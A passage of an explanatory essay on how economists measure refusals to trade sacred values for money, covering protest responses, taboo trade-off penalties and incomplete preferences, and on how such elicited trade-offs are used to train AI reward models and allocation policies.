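Economists call a strict priority for one good a lexicographic preference, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. A resident with this preference would take the cheaper of two equally safe plans, while one who never looked at the prices would pick between them at random.

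### Asking people why they refused

Researchers seldom run all of these tests. They usually ask people who won't pay to pick from a list of possible reasons, then sort the answers into protests and true zeros, where the good is worth nothing to the person or they can't afford it. In choice experiments, they often ask for reasons only from people who chose the current situation every time, as *Economic valuation of a holistic rewilding approach in multifunctional landscapes* did in Germany.

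Who counts as a protester depends heavily on the researcher. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 people in Germany how much more they would pay for eggs and pork if farmers treated the animals better. They counted "animal welfare is a moral question and cannot be regulated with money" as a protest reason, along with needing more information, which could just be confusion. When a protester had to have offered nothing for at least one improvement, 8.7% of people qualified, but the share rose to 32.3% when anyone who gave a protest reason counted. Most protesters had therefore named a price, and a survey that asks for reasons only from people who offer nothing would miss them.

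Frey and Pirscher conclude that almost none of the zeros were true zeros, but they counted a zero as true only if the person said animal welfare was not one of their goals. Someone who cares about chickens but has no money to spare also has a true willingness to pay of zero. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 people refused to contribute to a fund for threatened birds. The researchers counted as true zeros both the 37% who said they couldn't afford it and the 32% who said they already gave to another cause.

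People may also misreport how they chose. Stephane Hess and David Hensher found in 2010 that people who said they had ignored an attribute often still responded to it, though less strongly than other people did. It would therefore be a mistake to set the attribute's weight to zero just because they said they ignored it.

Raising the offer tests a refusal to trade more directly than asking about motives. Work by Michael Lockwood in 1999 and by Rosenberger and colleagues in *Measuring dispositions for lexicographic preferences of environmental goods* (2003) suggests that some people who appear to give one value strict priority do trade when the compensation rises. But a refusal at the highest offer doesn't show whether the person would accept twice as much. The same problem arises with people who accept every price, such as the 28.1% in the Deepwater Horizon survey who accepted the highest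 tax, $435. They might have paid $500 or $5,000. *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, by Parsons and Myers, tabulates the share of people who accepted the highest price in studies published between 1990 and 2015.

The steps between offers can also be too coarse. In the composite time trade-off, the smallest amount people can give up is usually six months out of ten years. Someone who would give up two months to be rid of mild back pain has a health weight of about 0.98, but the interviewer records a 1, the same as for someone who would give up nothing.

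### How many people refuse

Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, collected 254 samples from 157 studies and found an average protest rate of about 18%, with a high of 59%. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, pooled the original answers of 52,935 people from 38 surveys and found a rate of 11%. Much of the difference arises because pooling gives larger surveys more weight, and the largest had few protesters. If each sample in the pooled data counted equally, the rate would be about 19%.

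The protest rates in that collection hardly seem to measure the same thing. In one choice experiment, 94% of people were unwilling to pay, but the researchers classed only two of those 208 people as protesters. In another survey, 51% were unwilling to pay, and the researchers classed all but two of those 134 people as protesters. The topics differed, and so did the follow-up questions. Some surveys asked for the one statement that best explained the refusal, while others asked people how far they agreed with each of several statements. An average protest rate therefore partly reflects how researchers question people and classify their refusals.

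Strict priority is harder to count. In Spash and Hanley's *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* (1994), interviewers asked 198 members of the public how much they would give, as a one-off donation, to a charity that would save a Highland pine forest from felling. They then asked whether animals, plants or ecosystems had a right to protection whatever it cost society. Three quarters (148 people) said yes, but 102 of them had just offered money, and the average offer across the whole sample was only £8. The other 46, 23% of the sample, had offered nothing. Spash and Hanley conclude that about a quarter of people had lexicographic preferences.

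That estimate could be too high. Of the 46 people, 31 said the law should protect biodiversity so that nobody has to pay, which is also a standard protest answer. The other 15 must have given different reasons, and the most common other reason for offering nothing was being unable to afford it. Besides, someone who puts forests before money should offer almost everything they own rather than nothing.

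The people who claimed absolute rights but offered a few pounds weren't necessarily inconsistent either. A person can think that society should protect the forest at any cost without wanting to bear that cost alone through a charity. Asking what payment people would accept to lose the forest would have been more revealing, since someone who gave it strict priority would refuse any sum. Spash and Hanley wanted to ask this but didn't have the funding.

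They also describe a 1991 American study by Thomas Stevens and colleagues, who estimated that about a quarter of respondents had lexicographic preferences for wildlife. Stevens and colleagues allowed for a minimum income below which people would stop paying for wildlife, which seems more realistic than assuming that people would spend everything they had for a small gain in wildlife. But about 70% of the answers fitted neither the lexicographic pattern nor the standard economic one, so the data were very noisy.

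In time trade-off interviews, the share of people who give up no time depends on how bad the health problem is, so a single rate would not be very informative. Angela Robinson, Paul Dolan and Alan Williams asked people in 1997 to explain their answers and found what they called a threshold of tolerability. Many people would not give up any of their life to avoid a mild problem, but would start trading once a problem became bad enough. People whose answers give a health weight of 1 may therefore still dislike the problem.

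### What refusals do to an average

Suppose each person's answers imply a value of a statistical life (VSL), and the values of those who trade are spread evenly from $0 to $20 million. Their mean and median are both $10 million. Now add people who would not accept extra risk for any amount of money, so that they make up 20% of the sample. Each of them is above every finite VSL. The median is then the value x at which half the sample lies below it:

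0.8 × x / 20 = 0.5, so x = 12.5

The median rises to $12.5 million and the mean no longer has a finite value. To publish a finite mean, an analyst has to do something with the refusals:

| Treatment of the 20% | Median, $ million | Mean, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete them | 10 | 10 |
| Count them as zero | 7.5 | 8 |
| Count them as $20 million | 12.5 | 12 |
| Count them as $100 million | 12.5 | 28 |
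| Count them as above any amount | 12.5 | No finite value |

Refusals affect the median less than the mean, because calculating the median requires only knowing whether each person's value is above or below it. But the median still depends on whether a refusal means "more than any sum" or "nothing". If more than half the sample refused every amount in the first sense, the median would not be finite either.

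Researchers usually delete protesters from the sample. This gives the right answer if protesters would otherwise have answered like everyone else, but they differ from other people in ways that probably affect their values. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that older people and parents were more likely to protest, while people with higher incomes and people who used the good were less likely to. Deleting protesters therefore changes whose preferences the survey measures. In Spash and Hanley's sample, removing the 31 people who wanted legal protection would raise the average offer from £8 to about £9.50.

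Removing protesters sometimes makes little difference. When Frey and Pirscher removed those who had offered nothing, the average premium for giving pigs more space rose only from €2.89 to €3.09. Removing unusually high offers had a much larger effect, cutting the average premium for eggs from farms that don't kill male chicks from €0.97 to €0.58. Frey and Pirscher had also excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans at the start because they don't buy the products. That makes sense for predicting pork sales, but it leaves out many of the people who had already refused this trade in their own lives.

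Analysts can also impute an answer for each protester from the answers of non-protesters of similar age, income and education. This keeps older and poorer people in the sample, but it still assumes that protesters would have answered like non-protesters with the same background, and the protest itself is evidence against that.

Latent class models treat the sample as a mix of a few hidden groups, each with its own weights, and estimate both the weights and each person's probability of belonging to each group. Researchers don't have to interpret anyone's reasons, and they can get a usable exchange rate for a group that responds to price even if another group refuses every offer. They can't get a rate for the refusers, because any large enough weight fits those choices and the estimate keeps growing until something other than the data stops it.

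The same should happen to a reward model trained only on choices like these, because when the choices all go one way, a larger score gap always fits them slightly better under the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight would then depend on when the developers stopped training or how strongly they penalised large scores. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of the survey studies.

Reporting refusals separately from prices loses the least information. In the example, a researcher would report that 80% of people traded, at a median of $10 million, and that 20% refused every offer up to the highest one, whose amount would also be given. Anyone who needs a single figure still has to decide how much the refusals count, but readers can at least see that decision.

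### A penalty for taboo trade-offs

Some people dislike trading lives for money but will still do it if the terms are good enough. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, adapted the random utility model to describe them. Leaving out the noise, the utility of an option becomes

V = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + t × I

where I is 1 if the option is worse than the alternative on a sacred value and better on an ordinary good, and 0 otherwise. The penalty t should be negative. It applies in one direction only, so accepting more deaths to save money incurs it, but spending money to prevent deaths doesn't.

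Chorus and colleagues asked 99 Dutch car commuters to vote for or against 16 versions of a national road plan. Each version raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. In a model that gave everyone the same weights, the penalty was −0.44, almost as large as the effect of 20 more minutes of travel, but it was only borderline significant. Adding the penalty reduced the average error in the predicted vote shares from 3.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

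The penalty improved the fit more when it could differ between people. In one such model, it had a mean of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53. If it is normally distributed, as that model assumes, about a third of the commuters had a positive penalty, which would mean they liked taboo trade-offs. It seems more likely that the penalty also picked up other differences between people. Chorus and colleagues didn't test whether other combinations of attributes would have fitted as well, or ask the commuters which attributes they held sacred.

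Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, tested the idea on larger Dutch samples. In the first experiment, 708 people each made 14 choices between health-insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and in the number of patients who would die because insurance didn't cover their treatment. Smeele and colleagues estimated one penalty for policies that cut premiums below their current level, and a smaller one for policies that raised both premiums and deaths but cost less than the alternative:

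| Insurance experiment | Standard model | Model with penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of 1,000 more deaths | −0.0399 | −0.0268 |
| Effect of €1 more a month | −0.0202 | −0.0467 |
| Penalty, premium below current level | None | −0.9458 |
| Penalty, premium above current level | None | −0.4308 |
| Willingness to pay per 1,000 lives saved | €1.98 a month | €0.57 a month |

The standard model put willingness to pay about 3.5 times higher than the model with penalties for taboo choices. Without a penalty term, it could account for people's reluctance to choose the cheaper, deadlier policy only by giving deaths a larger weight and money a smaller one. Dividing the other model's penalties by its weight on money implies that people would pay €20.26 a month to avoid one kind of taboo choice and €9.23 a month to avoid the other.

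A large apparent taboo penalty could reflect moral discomfort, but it could also come from people simply picking the policy with fewer deaths, without noticing how many fewer. Smeele and colleagues avoided pairs in which one policy was better in every respect. With only two attributes, this meant the policy with more deaths was always cheaper, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The road experiment can separate them better because it included plans that raised both deaths and taxes, but it had only 99 participants.

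In the second experiment, 691 people chose between policies to fund the repair of damaged donor organs for transplant. The policies differed in deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life and premiums. The average penalty was close to zero, and willingness to pay was about €2.83 a month per 100 lives without the penalty term and €2.93 with it.

Comparing the two experiments casts doubt on both sets of prices. About 14 million Dutch adults pay health premiums, so if the deaths in each experiment are yearly totals, the standard model implies a value per life of about €330,000 in the insurance experiment and €4.8 million in the organ experiment. People may care more about patients on a waiting list, but a 14-fold difference suggests that they also responded too little to the number of deaths, which was in the thousands in the insurance experiment.

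Latent class models show how much people varied. For insurance, the most cost-conscious group (17% of people) would pay €0.17 a month per 1,000 lives, while the group most concerned about deaths (31%) would pay €2.98. To avoid a taboo choice that cut premiums below their current level, the cost-conscious group would pay €6.84 a month and the group concerned about deaths would pay €38.29. The group concerned about deaths was less likely to be religious than the largest group, so religious belief doesn't explain its aversion. For organs, the taboo penalty reached even marginal significance in only one of four groups, about 16% of people. *Understanding moral trade-offs in pandemic response*, a later Dutch experiment with 1,045 people, found taboo aversion in two of four groups.

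The method biases these results towards the theory. Whenever a group had a significantly positive penalty, Smeele and colleagues set it to zero, arguing that a liking for taboo trade-offs contradicts the theory and probably reflects careless answers. They may be right, but this meant that their group models could show an aversion to taboo trade-offs and never a liking for them.

### Whether the penalty should count

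Smeele and colleagues describe a choice between Policy A, which cuts premiums by €5 a month and leads to 5,000 more deaths, and Policy B, which raises premiums by €15 and prevents 10,000 deaths. Their published coefficients predict that 60% of people would choose B. If we remove the penalty but keep the other weights, the prediction falls to 37%. So the choice between the policies depends on whether the penalty reflects what people value or distorts how they choose.

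Chorus and colleagues say their model describes behaviour and is not meant to guide policy. They suggest that the penalty probably matters less when a government imposes a policy, because citizens may not feel the discomfort of a trade they didn't make. The hospital experiments by Tetlock and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since participants were outraged by a trade that someone else had made.

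The penalty also changes with wording. Chorus and colleagues cite an experiment by Tetlock in which a government saved $100 million by cutting spending on a toxic waste clean-up, reducing the number of lives it would save from 400 to 200. Support for the decision ranged from 35% to 72% depending on how the researchers described it. If a reassuring sentence can remove much of the aversion, it is hard to treat all of it as a settled preference about outcomes. But people can also have good reasons to object to how officials make a decision, and a description of the officials' motives is relevant to those objections.

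The size of the payment matters too. In Kirsten Howard's study of organ donation, which Chorus and colleagues also cite, offering a reward made people less inclined to donate a relative's organs, but a much larger reward made them more inclined. At least for the people who changed their minds, this fits a fixed penalty that a large enough payment can outweigh better than it fits an absolute refusal.

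The most defensible approach is to estimate the penalty separately, use it to predict which policies people will accept, and argue openly about whether it should affect which policy is best. Adding it to the weight on lives is worse than keeping it as a separate term or removing it, because the inflated weight then applies to choices that nobody finds taboo. Developers could make this mistake if annotators mark down responses that openly trade safety for money. The reward model might then overvalue small safety gains everywhere.

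A standard reward model can't represent the penalty exactly, because the penalty depends on the alternative and the model scores each response on its own. Suppose three policies are safe, riskier and riskiest, and each step towards risk saves enough money to add 0.6 to utility after subtracting the value of the extra deaths. With a penalty of 1, people prefer the safe policy to the riskier one and the riskier one to the riskiest, because each step changes utility by 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. But they prefer the riskiest policy to the safe one, because two steps incur only one penalty and so add 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Chorus and colleagues leave open how their model relates to the usual axioms of rational choice, but this example shows that their model can violate transitivity.

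### Letting people avoid the choice

None of these models can show that a person is unable to rank two options, because the researchers require an answer. In three experiments on gambles for money, people could avoid choosing.

In *Are Preferences Complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants pay a small fee to postpone choosing between a lottery and a sure amount. Someone who knows which option they prefer, or knows they are indifferent, has no reason to pay for a delay. Participants paid often enough for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to reject the assumption that preferences are complete. However, some participants may have hoped to understand the lottery better later, in which case they were unsure of their preference but might still have had one.

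Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty*, had people choose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or leave the choice to chance. As one gamble gets better, a person with complete preferences should be indifferent at one point at most. Many participants left the choice to chance over a range of gambles, as they would if they couldn't rank them. But someone with complete preferences may also like randomising because it spreads the risk of unknown odds.

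In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say that they couldn't rank two gambles. Payment was based on preferences estimated from each person's rankings, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. About 40% reported at least one pair they couldn't rank, though most did so rarely. The results were similar when the odds were known, so imprecise tastes seem to matter more than imprecise beliefs. Participants' answers became less consistent when they were forced to choose. Reward-model developers should expect the same problem, since annotators often have to pick one of two responses.

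These experiments are good evidence that some preferences are incomplete, but they involve small sums of money, not lives or friendships. They also suggest a way to distinguish people who can't rank two options from people with a strict priority. Someone who always puts lives before money should find the choice easy, as the students in Zurich did with most taboo choices, and shouldn't pay to postpone it, while someone who can't rank the options might. Researchers could let people taking an ordinary survey about safety and money postpone a choice for a small charge, then compare those who pay with those who immediately refuse every trade.

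## Eliciting trade-offs from people for AI systems

Economists and psychologists ran most of the studies above for regulators, courts and health services. A few recent projects use similar methods to give an AI system its exchange rates. Some ask people for prices and others for choices or written instructions, and each runs into problems that were predictable from the older research.

### Prices for chatbot responses

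Whitfill and Slocum proved that win-loss labels can't show how much each prompt matters, so they also collected prices. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, covers more than 25,000 pairs of responses from two public collections of chatbot conversations. For each pair, a labeller picked the better response and stated the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. Five labellers did the work for about $15 an hour. They reported informally that a label with a price took 6–10% longer than one without.

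Ordinary DPO widens the score gap between the better and worse response in every pair. Whitfill and Slocum instead train the model so that the gap is proportional to the stated price. If a labeller prices one improvement at $5 and another at $1, the first gets five times the gap of the second.

In their first test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, training on prices favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and training on win-loss labels did so 83.3% of the time. Both figures count a method as correct when the labeller liked the two models equally. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. Leaving out the 12 ties among these, prices were right 32 times and win-loss labels four times.

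The difference is large, but the test suits prices unusually well, because someone who has priced three improvements can judge the whole models by adding up the prices. Nobody could do that for two real chatbots. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the test and expanded one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be smaller.

They then used the real prices to train a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the test pairs by whether the better response won on substance or on style:

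| Test | Trained on win-loss labels | Trained on prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks new pairs correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the model trained on prices gave up some style for substance. But guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly, so neither model had learned much about which response people prefer. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the model trained on prices ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the other 50%, while with a stronger one both ranked only 34% correctly. The model trained on prices did at least as well as the other at every setting, but the results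 vary so much that it is hard to say how much prices help.

Labellers stated what they would pay but did not actually pay it. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by citing Murphy and colleagues' review of hypothetical bias, which they take to show that stated and real payments usually don't differ much. A bigger problem than exaggeration may be that a labeller pricing advice about chest pain usually has no chest pain, so the price is partly a guess about what the advice is worth to someone else. Whitfill and Slocum also say they want to satisfy the developer's preference, which is different again from what a labeller would pay.

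They also divide each labeller's prices by that labeller's standard deviation. Suppose one person's prices have a standard deviation of $4 and another's have a standard deviation of 40 cents. Dividing makes a $4 improvement for the first person count the same as a 40-cent improvement for the second. This makes sense if the second person is poorer or just uses smaller numbers. But if the second person cares a tenth as much about what chatbots say, the division erases a real difference in strength of preference.

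The labellers also priced different pairs. If one labeller got more medical questions, that person's prices would vary more because the stakes varied more, and the division would shrink the value of every medical correction in the batch. Developers could avoid this by having everyone price a shared set of pairs and using only that set to work out each person's scale. Whitfill and Slocum had a small shared set, but they used it to check how often labellers agreed, which was about 67% of the time.

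### Choosing between transplant systems

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to choose between whole systems for allocating donated hearts. In one question, Option A gained 9.7 years of life per donor, and 53.5% of patients who didn't get a heart survived their first year on the waiting list. Option B raised these figures to 10.4 years and 67.4%, but lowered the transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities from 62.6% to 57.2%. The screen also showed national totals, such as 692 fewer deaths a year under Option B. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

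The 26 people who finished answered 40 questions on average, though one needed only 17 and another 74. The table gives the average of their weights, which add up to 1, and how much the weights varied between people:

| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained per donor | 5–22 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
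| Transplant rate within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Miles a heart travels | 0–1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each weight is the value of moving an outcome across its whole range, so we divide it by the range to get the value of one unit. A year of life per donor is worth 0.37 / 17 = 0.0218, and a percentage point of waiting-list survival is worth 0.28 / 50 = 0.0056. The exchange rate is the ratio of these two values, so one more year per donor makes up for a loss of about 3.9 percentage points of survival.

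The totals on the screen make this rate easier to judge. One more year per donor adds about 3,500 years of life annually across the country, and 3.9 points of survival equal about 194 deaths. On average, then, participants treated one death on the waiting list as equivalent to about 18 years of life gained by transplant recipients.

Individuals differed a great deal. Someone who weighted years of life one standard deviation above the mean and survival one standard deviation below it would give up 20 points of survival for an extra year per donor. With the deviations reversed, that person would give up only 1.2 points.

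To check the weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each person ten more randomly chosen questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call". The researchers had treated those 12 as exact ties, which a weighted sum almost never produces, so nearly all of them counted as errors.

Reading "too close to call" as a tie could do more harm while the method is still learning the weights. A preference rules out only the weights on one side of a line, whereas a tie rules out nearly all weights except those on or very near the line. But a person might also say "too close to call" because they can't rank the options or have stopped concentrating, and the method may then rule out the weights that describe them best.

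Zilberstein and colleagues excluded another 22 people, who quit after about eight questions on average. They may have been bored, but if some left because they objected to trading one group of patients against another, the averages describe only people willing to make such trades. The sample came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so it isn't a guide to what patients or the public would choose.

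Zilberstein and colleagues then used the average weights to train an allocation policy on records from early 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year. The policy achieved 95% of the utility of an ideal allocation made with advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive, compared with 66% for the current US rules. However, a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, and it doesn't require a survey.

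These percentages also depend on which outcome counts as zero utility. Measuring progress from the current rules to the ideal allocation avoids this problem. The trained policy covers 84% of that distance and the simple rule 77%.

Under the mean weights, about nine tenths of the simulated improvement over the current rules comes from years of life per donor, which rise from 4.5 (below the range in the survey) to 10.1. Waiting-list survival stays between 87.3% and 87.6% under every policy, so the exchange rate between the two most heavily weighted objectives hardly affected the result. The study shows that developers can turn elicited weights into a working policy, but it is a weak test of whether the weights are right.

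### Outcomes or individual decisions

Most earlier studies of organ allocation asked people which of two patients should get an organ, or which patient features should count for more. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. For example, someone might always choose the sickest patient because they think this saves the most lives. If very sick patients often die soon after a transplant, that belief is wrong, and a policy fitted to such choices will repeat the mistake. If people instead choose between outcomes, they state what they want, and a simulation is used to find how to achieve it.

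Asking only about outcomes misses moral views about how to treat individuals. A person may believe that whoever has waited longest has the best claim, or that doctors should ignore a patient's criminal record, even if another rule would produce better totals. People could not express either view through the six outcomes.

Choices between individuals also don't always follow a weighted sum. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who care whether a kidney patient has any dependents but not how many. Suppose such a person sees patients with no, one or two children equally often. A straight line fitted to the values this person assigns gives each child half the value of having any children. This undervalues the first child and gives value to the second, which adds none for this person.

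Some people choose between patients by counting how many features favour each one. For them, one extra year of life counts as much as twenty, so no exchange rate between years of life and another feature describes their choices. Cousins and colleagues fit a model that first learns how a person simplifies each feature, for instance by applying a threshold, and then combines the results. It predicted choices between kidney patients at least as well as earlier models.

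Annotators who compare two chatbot responses are also judging individual decisions. Developers could instead ask about outcomes, such as whether people prefer a chatbot that makes fewer medical errors or one that refuses fewer harmless requests, with a rate given for each. They would then need to predict reliably how training changes those rates. The heart study based its predictions on decades of patient records.

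### Whether people repeat their moral choices

These methods all assume that a person would give much the same answers a week later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

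In the larger of two experiments, 52 of the 82 recruits answered enough questions for the analysis. People made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86–88% of the time on three pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions about 24% of the time.

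Accidental selections don't seem to explain the changed answers. A window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. Answers changed most often when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

A random utility model with fixed weights also predicts that people will sometimes change their answers. When the scores of two options differ by 1.8, a person makes their usual choice 86% of the time, and when the scores are equal, they choose each option half the time. So changed answers alone don't show that anyone's values changed.

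Unstable answers still cause a problem for measurement because close calls are the most informative questions. Almost any reasonable weights predict the choice of a patient who is better in every way. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, finding where a person switches from one patient to the other requires hard questions, which get the least stable answers. Methods that choose each question to narrow the weights quickly, as Zilberstein and colleagues' does, will tend to ask such questions. Repeating a few of them on another day would show how much a single answer can be trusted.

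To find out whether the weights themselves change, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. The small gap is a misleading measure of how much more people resemble themselves than strangers, because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers, while the models compared between people were fitted to all their sessions. Even a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly produced models that agreed only 89% of the time.

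Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On repeated questions, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. The researchers also used median splits to classify each person's answers and fitted model as stable or unstable. Models fitted to individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both than for the 147 who were stable in both. For a single model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points.

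Some of that extra error is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual choice 15% of the time, no model can expect to predict more than 85% of their answers. But in three of four comparisons, errors for the least stable group also grew as more questions separated the training data from the test. Random noise around fixed weights wouldn't cause that, so some of these people probably changed how they decided.

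People with stable answers changed too, relying more and more on the features that mattered most to them. Fatigue could explain this, in which case developers should prefer the early answers. But people may also have been working out what they thought as they answered, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell these explanations apart from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

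### Choices or written instructions

People may not be able to explain their preferences well. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of money lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants could look back at their choices while they wrote, and some of their pay depended on decisions made by AI agents. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Two agents, both copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict these new choices, one from the earlier choices and the other from the instructions.

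The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%, compared with 65% for the model with no information about the person. Two choices between lotteries of similar value were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions.

The problem seems to be how participants wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Results also varied between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Participants couldn't reliably tell which agent worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better agent to decide for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

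Ellis and Huang got similar results overall with GPT-5.4, but the instructions it wrote did no better than the participants' own. An agent using GPT-5.4's instructions was right 71% of the time, compared with 74% when GPT-5.4 followed the instructions Claude had written. When an agent had both a person's choices and their instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Developers who collect both will therefore have to decide which should take priority, since otherwise the model's earlier training will determine it.

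In the heart-transplant study, thirteen of the participants explained some of their answers in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models both the answers and the explanations. The best model predicted 79% of new answers, compared with 82% for the fitted weights alone. With so few people, this shows only that the explanations didn't add much.

Learning from examples may work especially well for choices between lotteries, because the new questions closely resembled the old ones. Written instructions could work better than examples when someone refuses to trade at all. A person can write "never recommend ending a friendship for money" in one sentence, but a list of offers they refused would look the same if they were only waiting for a higher offer.

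## How reward models combine objectives or leave them uncombined

After collecting people's choices, prices or instructions, developers must decide how the exchange rates enter the system. They can let the training data determine the rates, write them into a formula, let each user set them, or set a limit on harm that then determines the rates. Some researchers argue that an AI system should have no exchange rate for certain values.

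### Rates from a prompt and rates from a formula

When a reward model learns from mixed data, the mixture helps set the exchange rate between objectives, as it did in Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness and harmlessness models. Developers who use an AI model to annotate data can also describe the trade-off they want. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) did this for the traffic lights at a simulated junction. They told a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, that the goal was to improve environmental impact while reducing traffic flow only marginally, if at all. The model made about 20,000 comparisons of traffic scenes per training run, at a cost of 10 to 20 cents, and a reward model learned from its answers.

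For comparison, they trained another controller on a hand-written weighted sum of vehicles passing and carbon emitted. They tried nine weightings and kept 0.7 for traffic and 0.3 for emissions. If the sum used the units they describe, one more vehicle offset 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, extra grams of carbon per second. The two controllers let through similar numbers of vehicles, but the one with hand-written weights emitted slightly less carbon, about 60 grams per second compared with 65.

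Using a prompt removed the need to search over weights, but it is hard to know what exchange rate a prompt implies. In another test, with equal traffic in both directions, a prompt asking for balance produced equal flow. The north–south share of the flow rose to 58% when the prompt asked the annotator to prioritise that road because of buses, and to 77% when it asked the annotator to "ensure" high flow because of possible emergency vehicles. The researchers could not have worked out these shares from the wording, so they had to train each controller to find out.

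### Rates that users choose

Other researchers keep a separate score for each objective and set the weights after training. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) trains one policy, or decision rule, that takes the weights as an input. A user could then ask the same self-driving system for more speed or more comfort. The policy did about as well on standard tests as one trained on the true rewards, and better on energy-management and highway-driving tasks. But the training data come from a teacher who compares behaviours under a stated set of weights. A computer program can apply those weights exactly, but a person would probably struggle to say which drive is better if safety counts for 0.6 and comfort for 0.4.

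Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, train a separate reward model on each teacher's comparisons, then train six policies that weight the teachers differently. In one simulation, one teacher wants a cheetah-like robot to run fast and another wants it to move slowly and save energy. Training one reward model on both teachers' pooled answers produced almost no progress. Averaging the two teachers' learned rewards also produced almost none, perhaps because the rewards largely cancelled out.

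This comparison favours a set of policies, because each teacher's score came from whichever policy suited that teacher best. Mu and colleagues' method is a fairer comparison because it also got six policies. The usual measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies can match or beat. The new method's hypervolume was clearly larger for a hopping robot (3.67 million against 2.27 million), but on the other three tasks the two methods were within a standard deviation of each other. On the cheetah task, 260 comparisons per teacher were enough for adequate policies, and the method also worked with three or four teachers. The teachers in these experiments were programs, but in a small test with human answers, the researchers acted as the teachers and gave 200 answers each in under half an hour.

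The system doesn't learn how much weight to give each teacher. Each person picks a policy from the finished set, which works if everyone can have their own robot, but people who share a robot still have to agree on an exchange rate.

Some pairs of goals need no such choice because one model can improve on both. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, paired helpfulness with seven other objectives and trained language models at several weights. Before training, they measured how often the two objectives favoured different responses, and how closely the starting model's scores on them were correlated:

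| Objective paired with helpfulness | Annotator | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | People | 3% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | People | 7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | People | 20% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| Longer responses | People | 23% | −0.16 | One |
| Shorter responses | People | 77% | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16% | 0.88 | None |
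| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | 0.81 | None |

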